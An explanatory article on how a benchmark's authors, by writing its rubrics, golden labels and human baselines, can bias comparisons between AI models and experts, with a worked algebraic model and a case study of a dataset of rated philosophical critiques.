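# Evaluation bias when a benchmark's authors also write its grading guidelines and golden labels

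## Who writes what in a benchmark graded by rubric

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models with one another and, often, with people. A program can score tasks that have one right answer, such as arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. A legal brief or an investment memo has no single right answer, so benchmark builders write a rubric, a list of criteria that graders use to score the work, usually with points attached. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing and sort rubrics by how finely they divide the work. An analytic rubric has separate marks for several qualities, while an atomic one lists statements that are each either true or false of the answer.

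The people who write a benchmark's grading criteria often also choose the tasks, decide which answers count as correct, and later publish the comparison between models and human experts. A person or model that shares their judgement therefore starts with an advantage, and an expert who reasonably disagrees with them loses points.

### One item, six jobs

In an invented item from a benchmark of policy advice, a town on a river can pay either to build a flood wall or to restore a wetland upstream, and the candidate must write the council a two-page recommendation. A hydrologist writes the task and assembles the flood maps and cost estimates. An economist writes the rubric, worth ten points: three for comparing costs over thirty years, three for counting the households that each option leaves exposed, two for naming the largest uncertainty, and two for a recommendation the council could act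 on. A retired planning officer supplies the golden label, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct, which in this case is a reference memo in favour of the wetland. If the item had instead asked which of two finished memos was better, the golden label would be the officer's choice.

Next, a language model and a civil engineer with no other connection to the project each write a memo. The engineer's score will serve as the human baseline for judging the model's. A grader, who may be a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers), marks both memos against the rubric. The model gets nine points, losing one on the exposed households. The engineer gets eight, having never named the largest uncertainty. Finally, an analyst decides which items to throw out as faulty, averages the rest and writes the claim that newspapers will quote, that the model now outperforms experts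 on policy advice.

In this example, six people fill the six roles, and any of them could object to another's work. In many real projects, the hydrologist and two colleagues would do everything, perhaps including the baseline, and their shared idea of good flood advice would shape the task, the rubric and the reference memo.

### Why one small team does most of it

The time needed to write a rubric explains much about who writes it. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to devise tasks. Each specialist also wrote the criteria for their own tasks, about 15 to 60 per task, and graded three models' answers against them. Reviewers checked each stage, but one person worked on the task from beginning to end, which took 10 to 20 hours. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), the rubric for summaries of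 court cases alone took more than ten hours of expert effort. In *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, each rubric and its supporting notes took many tens of hours, and one of the replicated paper's own authors helped with each.

A second specialist who takes over halfway has to read all the files the first one read. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) accepted that extra work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark covering tasks from 44 occupations. Industry professionals wrote the tasks and produced the human versions of the work, and the team had other professionals rank the human and model versions with the labels removed. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the design called for nine comparisons per task for every model. The paper lists cost among the benchmark's limitations.

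People qualified to write the questions and grade the answers are also scarce. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) limited their question set, BFF-Bench, to business and finance so that the people who could write the questions would also be available to grade the answers. They knew this made the set less diverse.

Many tasks also have no answer that anyone can look up. Baig, Joren and Benton point out in *TASTE* that research on the risks of misaligned AI often involves forecasts about future systems, with no ground truth to check them against. The golden label for such a task has to come from somebody's judgement, and the benchmark's builders can most easily use their own. For example, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated critiques of philosophical positions themselves in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*.

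Giving a role to a language model does not necessarily make that role independent of the people in the others. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafted each rubric from the expert's reference answer, and the original task writer or another expert then finished the draft. Checks can also come from a benchmark's own authors. *RubricAtlas* (2026), a set of rubrics for long research reports by AI agents, had its first author audit the model judges' decisions without seeing them, and it labels the exercise "not independent expert validation".

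Surveys of who labels data only partly show how often the same people write a benchmark's rubric and its labels, because they don't record who wrote the rubric. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine-learning papers in social computing and found that, of the 74 that collected their own human labels, 22 used the papers' authors as labellers, more than any other group. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract 2,667 labelling tasks from papers on language technology. Authors did the labelling in 6.7% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and in 10.5% from 2022 to 2025, and the team suspects that papers evaluating models underreport labelling by authors. The two surveys can't be combined to show a trend because they cover different fields and count different things.

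Setting the human baseline is the role most often left unfilled. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 146 benchmark papers compared models with people and 305 did not. Outside experts, meaning qualified people who had no part in building the benchmark, can supply the baseline. In *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of skill in choosing experiments, domain experts set the baseline for each task that has passed three checks, and the builders then freeze the task.

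### Judging work and producing it

Benchmarks of this sort come in two designs, and authorship enters them at different points.

In a test of judgement, the candidate reads finished work and says how good it is, or which of two pieces is better. The score is agreement with the golden labels. Baig and colleagues use this design in a test where a model reads two research proposals and earns credit for picking the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The human baseline is then a second person's ratings. If the label's author and an outside expert weigh originality against feasibility differently, the outside expert is marked wrong on every item where that difference changes the answer.

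In a test of production, the candidate makes something and a rubric scores it. Ruan and colleagues had models summarise court cases of more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An LLM judge then compared each summary with a lawyer's reference summary on 26 checklist items. The authors' views affect the score through the choice of checklist items and the content of the reference summary, so an outside expert can lose points by writing a different summary. *GDPval* is also a test of production, but its graders rank whole pieces of work against each other, so fewer of the authors' preferences can be written into a checklist beforehand.

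### Authorship bias and the errors that resemble it

Authorship bias is a systematic shift in scores that arises because the benchmark's authors wrote the rubric or the golden labels. In the flood memos, the engineer left out the largest uncertainty but spent half a page on how long each option would take to build, because the next flood season was eight months away. The rubric gave no points for building time. If the economist had given it the two points assigned to uncertainty, the engineer would have scored ten and the model, which never mentioned building time, would have scored seven. Both rubrics are defensible and nobody cheated, but regrading under the original rubric, however carefully, would not have given the engineer those two points.

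The shift need not favour the model. A rater who had helped write the rubric, or worked closely with those who did, would probably have outscored the engineer, and using such raters as the baseline would have made the model look worse.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured how much the choice of rubric changes a score. A language model independently wrote three rubrics for each coding task, and 400 proposed code changes were graded five times under each rubric. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings under the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). One model wrote all three rubrics from the same instructions, so rubrics by authors with different convictions would probably differ more. The choice of rubric can also change which agent ranks first. In *RubricAtlas*, this happened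 on half of the tasks when the rubric was restricted to questions that a single source report supported.

A model can also write the grading criteria and reference answers. Wang and colleagues criticise a rival benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both. The same model then came out far ahead, with more than 48.5 points out of 50 on each of four scales, and they attribute this lead to its role in writing the benchmark. A strong model might have led anyway, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

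Three other faults produce misleading scores and call for different remedies.

Random label errors are slips, such as a cost copied from the wrong row into a reference memo. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot questions, and found that 15 of GPT-4's reference answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They could work out the correct answers and replace the faulty ones. Extra raters help with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but raters who think as the benchmark's authors do only make a biased label look more reliable.

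Training-data contamination means that a model was trained on the test items or their answers. Wang and colleagues keep half of *ProfBench* private to guard against it. Keeping items private does not reduce authorship bias, which is just as strong on items no model has seen.

The last is the tendency of an LLM judge to score its own answers too highly, which is a fault in applying the rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) helps separate this from the effect of authorship. Six model configurations both answered and graded 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. With a rubric, the judges showed no preference for their own answers, and when the researchers removed parts of the rubric, they found that most of its effect came from the answer key. The sample is small, but it shows how a benchmark can be free of judge bias and still depend heavily on whoever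 wrote the key.

Authorship bias can have the most effect where no proof, experiment or program test can settle the answer. The flood memo is such a case, because an outside expert can disagree about it but can't prove anyone wrong. The answer to one BFF-Bench question, however, can be checked by calculation. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April, for payments of 3,000, 9,000 and 9,000 dollars, and the question asks how the lease affects its accounts for the year to 31 December. The total of 21,000 dollars comes to 10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is 7,875. The company has already paid 3,000, which leaves 4,875 as accrued expense. The same group of professionals wrote the questions and reference answers and graded the responses, but if they had made a mistake on this question, an outside accountant could prove it.

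### Four measures of agreement

Because the golden label is so often a judgement, much of the evidence about these benchmarks is data on inter-rater agreement, which is how closely people agree when they judge the same items independently. The same measures are also used to compare a model with the label.

**Percentage agreement** is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If they mark ten memos pass or fail and agree on eight, it is 80%. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% between their human graders. The measure's weakness is that raters can often agree by guessing, since two people flipping coins to choose pass or fail would agree half the time.

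**Chance-corrected agreement** discounts the agreement expected from guessing. Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two raters, is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Suppose two raters each pass five memos out of ten and agree on eight. Expected agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Now suppose each passes nine and fails one, and they fail different memos. They still agree on eight, but expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa falls to about −0.11. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found high percentage agreement but low corrected values in several categories because the labels were lopsided in this way. Over all categories, their annotators reached 79.2% agreement and an average of 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows more than two raters.

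A bad rubric can still produce a high kappa. When Wang and colleagues had two more specialists re-mark 1,127 answer-and-criterion pairs, Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was an excellent 0.912. But the specialists were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric. Graders may also agree because they misunderstand a guideline in the same way, as *TripleGrader* (2026) warns. *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, had an independent expert vote on the criteria themselves, with 93.9% agreement. That is a better test of a rubric, though the vote can't cover criteria the author never thought of.

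**Pearson correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. If one rater gives three memos 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.5. If the second rater gives 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, even though the two raters never gave the same score. An outside expert who scores every memo lower than the authors do by the same amount therefore also has a correlation of 1 with them. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, one pair of human raters had a correlation of 0.72 but gave identical scores only 53% of the time.

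**Pairwise ranking error** measures how much a model's ranking differs from the human rater's, regardless of the size of the scores. Lower is better. Cooper and colleagues define it over pairs of critiques of the same position: 0 if the model puts the pair in the same order as the human rater, 1 if it reverses them, and ½ if it scores them equally. They leave out pairs that the human rated equally, average over the pairs for each position, and then average over positions. Suppose the golden scores for memos A, B and C are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and a model gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The model orders A and B correctly (0), ties A with C (½) and reverses B and C (1), so its error is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A weighted form multiplies each error by the gap between the golden scores, so the tie counts for ½ × 0.5 and the reversal for 1 × 0.1, and the average drops to about 0.12. The weights come from the human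 rater's scores alone, so whoever wrote the labels also determines how much each of the model's mistakes counts.

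## How authorship shifts the scores of models and experts

The authors' judgement can affect a benchmark's scores through the labels, the rubric, unwritten grading habits, the choice of items, discussion among raters, and model-assisted label checking. Some of these favour people close to the authors and others favour models, so we can't tell who gained just from knowing that the authors wrote the labels.

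### Contestable labels and missing alternatives

A golden label can record one side of a reasonable disagreement, as the retired planning officer's preference for the wetland does.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, measured how often outsiders agree with benchmark labels. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, morality and social support, and 117 people recruited online answered them with sliders. On average, the answers matched the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 72% on whether an act is morally permissible but only 45% on whether a remark is supportive, below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant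 definitely supportive. The participants were not experts, and carelessness may explain some mismatches, but it would not make people lean towards the opposite of the label.

Adding experts does not necessarily solve the problem. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes how to calibrate LLM judges against experts' labels, uses the term "reasonable pluralism" for cases where competent experts deeply disagree. Under its procedure, a larger group of experts then decides these cases using the same guidelines. That puts more votes behind the label, but anyone who sides with the minority still loses the point, and whoever wrote the guidelines still determines what the group votes on.

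A rubric or reference answer can also leave out a valid alternative. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question about metal fatigue from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Solving it requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, so anyone who assumes one million, an equally standard choice, loses the point. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Correcting those 16 would help everyone, but changing ten million to one million in the fatigue question would only change who loses the point. The remedy for that question is to state the assumption or accept both answers.

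*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that LLM judges that relied only on reference answers gave low scores to correct answers the references omitted. Averaging scores from several graders cannot remove this error if they all use the same references, because they all make it.

### Unwritten rules and the choice of items

The flood rubric gives two points for naming the largest uncertainty, but it doesn't specify whether "future rainfall is hard to predict" earns both points or whether the memo must state how much rainfall would change the recommendation. The economist who wrote the rubric knows, as does anyone who has graded a few memos with the economist, but an outside expert has only the written text.

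*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts in marking people's mathematical work. In two of its examples, the judge had the rubric and identified the student's key error, but penalised it less heavily than the experts did and so gave too many marks. The experts consistently insisted on the steps that the rubric required.

People may also have difficulty applying guidelines when some of the rules are unwritten. FOTRES is a tool for assessing the risk that an offender will reoffend, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* compares two studies of how well its users agree. A pilot study that was not independent found "excellent" agreement, while a small independent study found low to medium agreement. Two small studies can differ by chance, but unwritten rules known only to the tool's developers could also explain the difference. Insider raters, who helped write a benchmark's rubric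 or worked closely with those who did, would know its unwritten rules, so a human baseline based on their scores would have an advantage over models and outside experts.

The choice of questions can favour either models or experts. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly. Those experts would therefore score 100% on the included questions they checked, and this selection probably raises the scores of other experts with similar training too.

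Filtering by models has the opposite effect. Suppose four models try each candidate question and the builders keep it if fewer than two succeed. When exactly one of the other three models succeeds, the question stays only if the fourth model fails. The fourth model's vote can therefore remove only questions that it answered correctly. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a model scores no higher on questions kept with its own vote than on those kept with an outside model in its place, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty persisted when the same models answered under a different prompt format. Filling half the panel with one line of models also put that line's other models at a small disadvantage. People who had no vote don't incur the penalty, so this kind of filter makes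 the human baseline look better relative to the models that voted.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering a test set with one model never improved the rank of other models built on the same base. On two of the sets, strong filtering also left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few answers could change the ranking.

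### Discussion and model-assisted checking

Suppose a civil engineer rates a memo 4 out of 10 and the planning officer who wrote the item rates it 8. After they discuss it, the engineer moves to 7. The officer may have pointed out a fact the engineer had missed, or the engineer may have deferred to the officer as the item's writer. The two ratings now look like close agreement between independent experts, and the ratings alone don't show which of these happened. If the label is an average that includes the engineer's rating, the engineer's agreement with the label rises further by arithmetic alone.

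*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) also found that LLM judges can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the annotation guidelines of three benchmarks without using the human labels. Five judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Editing a guideline is different from holding a meeting, so the result does not show how far human raters yield to an author.

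When people see a model's suggestions before labelling, their labels can shift towards the model's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 online workers. Five workers labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups worked alone, while others first saw labels suggested by a model. The overlap between the workers' labels and GPT-4's was 40% when they worked alone and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the page displayed them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the shift.

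The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people working alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The same procedure raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.44 to 0.79. Other models could gain too, because Llama's labels matched GPT-4's at 0.62, better than either model matched the unassisted workers. The share of labels on which all five workers agreed rose from 8% to 38% when the page highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, so the labels influenced by GPT-4 would have looked more reliable on the usual check of label quality. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist such suggestions better than online workers. A model that drafts the rubric could sway people towards its judgement in the same way.

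Auditing labels later can also change a comparison between models and experts. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing the answers of the twelve models under test. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, rejected it on 125 of them. Dropping these questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the models' order, but a human baseline taken on the full set would no longer have been comparable with the models' new scores. Models did the entire audit, and the researchers released its reasons so that clinicians could review them.

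### A small model of who gains

Simple algebra shows how large these shifts can be and why they can favour either models or experts. Each step is exact, although the numbers are invented.

Suppose a person's rating of a memo is Q + V + E. Q is the memo's true quality and has variance 1. V is a personal view or the view of a school of thought, such as a general preference for wetlands, and has variance 0.3. E is noise, for example from a lapse of attention, and has variance 0.2. The three parts are independent, so a person's ratings have variance 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. The author's ratings serve as the golden labels. Each rater's score is the Pearson correlation with these labels, which is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.

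An insider who shares the author's view has both Q and V in common with the labels, so the insider's covariance with the labels is 1.3. An outside expert whose view is unrelated to the author's has only Q in common with them, so the covariance is 1. Model A's output has no view component and has an error variance of 0.35. Model B's output includes the author's view, V, and has a noise variance of 0.5.

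| Rater | Variance | Correlation with the author's labels | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.5 | 1.3 / 1.5 = 0.87 | 1 / √1.5 = 0.82 |
| Outside expert | 1.5 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 1 / √1.5 = 0.82 |
| Model A, without the author's view | 1.35 | 1 / √(1.5 × 1.35) = 0.70 | 1 / √1.35 = 0.86 |
| Model B, with the author's view | 1.8 | 1.3 / √(1.5 × 1.8) = 0.79 | 1 / √1.8 = 0.75 |

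The insider and the outside expert are equally accurate, yet the insider scores 0.20 higher. Model A judges quality better than either of them, but it would score well below a human baseline set by the insider and only slightly above one set by the outside expert. Model B is the least accurate of the four, yet it scores higher than Model A and well above the outside expert. The bias can therefore favor or disadvantage a model, depending on the model and on who sets the human baseline.

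A perfect judge, whose ratings equal Q, would correlate only 1 / √1.5 = 0.82 with the labels, while the insider scores 0.87. However accurately a model judged Q, it could match the insider only by learning the author's view.

Averaging the labels of more insiders slightly widens the gap between insiders and the outside expert. If the label is the average of ten people who share the author's view, its noise variance falls to 0.02 and its total variance to 1.32. Another insider then scores 0.92 and the outside expert 0.71. If the ten people have unrelated views instead, their views average out along with their noise, the label's variance falls to 1.05, and the insider and the outside expert both score 0.80.

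The same model can represent discussion between the author and the outside expert. Suppose that after a meeting the expert's view is half their own and half the author's. The variance of the blended view is 0.15, the covariance with the label is 1.15, and the expert's score rises from 0.67 to 0.81. Some of the gain is real, because blending two views cancels part of each, and the expert's correlation with true quality rises from 0.82 to 0.86. But Model A has the same correlation with true quality and scores only 0.70.

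Whether a real model resembles Model A or Model B depends on whose views it has learned. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a Thai bar exam on which three examiners split into a majority and a defensible minority over a point the grading regulation didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading and none reproduced the minority's. One exam is weak evidence of a general tendency, but if models usually favor the prevailing view, authors who hold it will overrate models and authors who dissent from it will underrate them.

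### How strongly reference answers steer graders

The algebra assumes that grades follow the author's label completely. Several experiments measure how closely LLM judges follow the material they receive.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested the effect of removing parts of the rubric on twelve questions. Six judges graded the same answers three times: with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. The paper measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the detailed criteria made no measurable difference to it. With neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

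The judges separated good answers from bad as clearly as before on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer unaided. On questions they could check only against the key, the spread of scores shrank to between 30% and 36% of its original size. A key therefore matters most where the judge has no other way to find the answer, which is also where the judge is least likely to notice that the key is one-sided. Each condition had only one round of grading and no human markers, and criteria might matter more for a policy memo than for an exam question with an official answer.

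Krumdick and colleagues gave judges wrong reference answers, which people had edited to change the final answer while keeping a similar style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 with a correct human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. Agreement was 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, so a plausible but wrong reference lowered agreement far more than an irrelevant one. Judges sometimes identified the error and overruled the reference, but the wrong reference usually led them to reject correct answers.

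The BFF-Bench professionals graded with their own team's references in front of them, so some of the 0.69 agreement between judge and expert may come from both using the same references. On a question of judgement, such agreement would make a one-sided reference look well validated.

Correct references can also mislead judges. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered answers to resemble the reference's approach without deserving a better grade. Judges favoured answers that followed the reference's method and marked down valid ones that did not, a tendency the paper calls solution fixation. In a test of locating errors in Olympiad mathematics, the reasoning model QwQ-32B misjudged 47% of the altered answers, compared with 11% of the unaltered ones. The references were official solutions, so the judges erred by treating one good method as the only one. Judges also overlooked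 weaknesses that the rubric did not mention, although this effect was smaller and almost absent where the scoring rules were precise. The six judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

References still helped on unaltered answers. With a reference, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.0% on the original pairs of answers but fell from 59.7% to 58.1% on the altered ones. Dropping the reference to avoid authorship bias would therefore make the judge less accurate on unaltered answers, especially on questions it can't answer alone.

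### When shared judgement is expertise

A benchmark's authors could object that their shared view is knowledge rather than bias. The planning officer may prefer the wetland after seeing three flood walls fail, and raters who worked with the officer may score well because they learned something true, in which case the outside expert deserves the lower score.

There is good evidence that authors' guidance can convey expertise. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, found that reference solutions and guidelines for each problem brought LLM graders close to human experts on Olympiad mathematics. But the knowledge in a mathematical solution can be checked. It is harder to assess whether guidance conveys expertise when it expresses a preference between two sound policies.

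Forensic psychology has faced the same dispute over tools that predict violence and other offending. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) pooled 83 studies of nine such tools. They compared the odds that a tool flagged people who went on to offend with the odds that it flagged people who did not. The resulting odds ratio, which is higher when a tool predicts better, was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers and 3.08 in independent studies.

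Designers may train raters better and follow the manual more closely, in which case skill would explain part of the gap. They may also leave poor results unpublished. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or rater agreement explained the gap, though they lacked the details to test this thoroughly. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the gap was no longer clear when the analysis counted only high-risk ratings as warnings. A later review, *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, says that developers' involvement often reflects real expertise with a tool but may still inflate its apparent accuracy. The designers in these studies did not decide who reoffended, so they had less influence over the results than authors who write a benchmark's golden labels.

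Ratings from several outside experts can help show whether insiders score higher because they share the authors' view or because they make smaller errors. If the only difference is smaller errors, error variances of 0.154 for insiders and 0.95 for outsiders would produce the same scores as before, 0.87 and 0.67. Two outside experts would then correlate only 1 / 1.95 = 0.51 with each other, less than the 0.67 they each correlate with the authors. If the insiders' advantage comes from a shared view, two outside experts with unrelated views would correlate 0.67 with each other, the same as with the authors. The outside experts must come from different schools of thought, because outsiders who share a view would also agree closely.

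This test fails if the authors know something that every outsider has missed. We can represent that case by counting the authors' view as part of true quality, which then has variance 1.3. Every correlation between raters stays the same, but the correlation with true quality is now 0.93 for the insider and 0.72 for the outside expert. The order of the two models also reverses, with Model B at 0.85 and Model A at 0.75. No number of further ratings could distinguish this case from the biased one.

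Agreement among models can't settle whether the key is wrong either. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* ranked benchmark items by signs of a faulty label and flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. The common pattern was that stronger models chose the same plausible wrong option, and the question writers had designed such options to mislead non-experts. In *From Small to Large*, however, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same rival answer to 94 of the questions that all twelve got wrong, and the audit faulted the key for 59 of them. A consensus against the key is a good reason to check it, but the check requires someone who knows the subject.

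Evidence that does not depend on the authors' ratings can show whether insiders know more or just share a preference for wetlands. The best evidence is the outcome, since in ten years the town will know whether the wetland held back the water. When outcomes take too long, builders can add questions from the same field that have provable answers, such as calculating a flood level. Insiders who know more should do better on these too, while a shared preference for wetlands would not help. The authors can also write down their reasons, and outside experts can read them alongside an equally careful case for the wall, with no names on either. If most of the experts are persuaded to favor the wetland, the authors probably knew something that the others had missed.

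## An example in which the authors are the human experts: rating philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments, since named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), for questions such as whether people have free will. These questions have no accessible truth to check against and no method that experts accept. Cooper and colleagues start from the idea that people can judge an argument even when they can't judge its conclusion. For instance, nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but an objection about infinite utilities clearly has little force against someone who defends utilitarianism only for a finite world.

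LMCA tests judgement. Its authors supplied the golden labels and nearly all of the human ratings that they compare with the models'. They published who rated what in enough detail that readers can see where authorship could have shifted the scores.

### The task, the rubric and one example

Each item pairs a position text, which may be one line or a long essay, with a critique that tries to refute it. The rater scores the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

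| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | What share of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
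| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The overall score starts as the product of centrality and strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. The rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. It is often unclear whether a critique is central but weak, or strong but beside the point, so models are scored using only the product.

Several rules in the rubric reflect a particular view of how to argue. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Appeals to authority add no strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores zero against dualism. A point also earns little if it is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position already knows it. These rules are defensible, but a philosopher who treats expert opinion as evidence would lose points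 under them, just as the civil engineer did under the flood rubric.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", using two premises that look purely descriptive. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Cooper and Oesterheld each gave it 0 overall and Nguyen gave it 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which can support the conclusion only if we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same three raters scored that critique 1, 0.95 and 1.

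The model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. To score such a mistake, Cooper and colleagues use a custom weighted loss, on which lower is better:

loss = 0.5 × gap in overall score + 0.2 × gap in centrality × strength + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue

If the human rater scores clarity below 0.5, only the overall score and clarity count, each with a weight of 0.5. Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Oesterheld differed from Cooper only on correctness, by 0.2, for a loss of 0.02. An outside logician could check who was right here. Many of the other items leave more room for reasonable disagreement.

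### Who did what

The table shows the division of labour in the version that the paper, dated September 2025, describes.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Position texts | Books (168), magazines, blogs and forums (108), language models (68), volunteers' philosophy coursework (41), other datasets (28), texts written by hand (27) |
| Critiques | Language models (478 of 951) and people, including the authors |
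| Final choice of the model-written critiques from the LLM-judge search | The authors |
| Rubric | The authors |
| Golden labels for ranking models | Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques |
| Second ratings by co-authors | Oesterheld (211), Kastner (130), Nguyen (103) |
| Second ratings by others | Gloor (43), Finnveden (25) |

Only a minority of the critiques have a second rating. The raters other than Cooper produced 512 ratings between them, and 222 of those were for one shared set of 52 critiques. So at most 342 critiques were rated by someone other than Cooper, and at least 609 were rated only by Cooper.

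Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden come closest to being outside experts, as neither is a co-author. But the acknowledgements thank both for discussions as well as ratings, and the team's November 2025 release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, describes all the raters meeting to talk through their disagreements. One of the position texts is a blog post by Oesterheld, who was also on the rating team, about self-locating beliefs (beliefs about where or when one is). There was debate about what the post's main conclusion was, which affects how central some critiques of it are.

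Even for contested arguments, different people can set the human baseline and judge the results. In *This House Debates AI*, a language model debated 20 experienced human debaters, who provided the baseline, and five independent raters scored each of the 100 anonymised debates.

### The co-authors' lead over GPT-5

The team compared a co-author with GPT-5, the best model in its 2025 ranking, on critiques that the co-author and Cooper had both rated. Cooper's first ratings were the benchmark for both. The figures are consistent in size with the custom weighted loss, on which GPT-5 scored 0.211 over the whole dataset.

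| Co-author | Critiques in common with Cooper | Co-author's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

All three co-authors' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. Oesterheld's loss was a third lower than GPT-5's, and Kastner's was about a fifth lower. The evidence for a difference is weaker for Kastner, whose interval overlaps with GPT-5's, but a paired comparison might still show one because both rated the same critiques.

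The three rows are not fully independent because they share the set of 52 critiques, half of Nguyen's total, and all use Cooper's labels. If Cooper has a habit that the co-authors know and GPT-5 doesn't, that habit would improve all three results. The paper also specifies first ratings only for Cooper. If the co-authors' ratings include scores they revised after talking to Cooper, some of the closeness came from those conversations.

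### Fifty-two critiques and two long meetings

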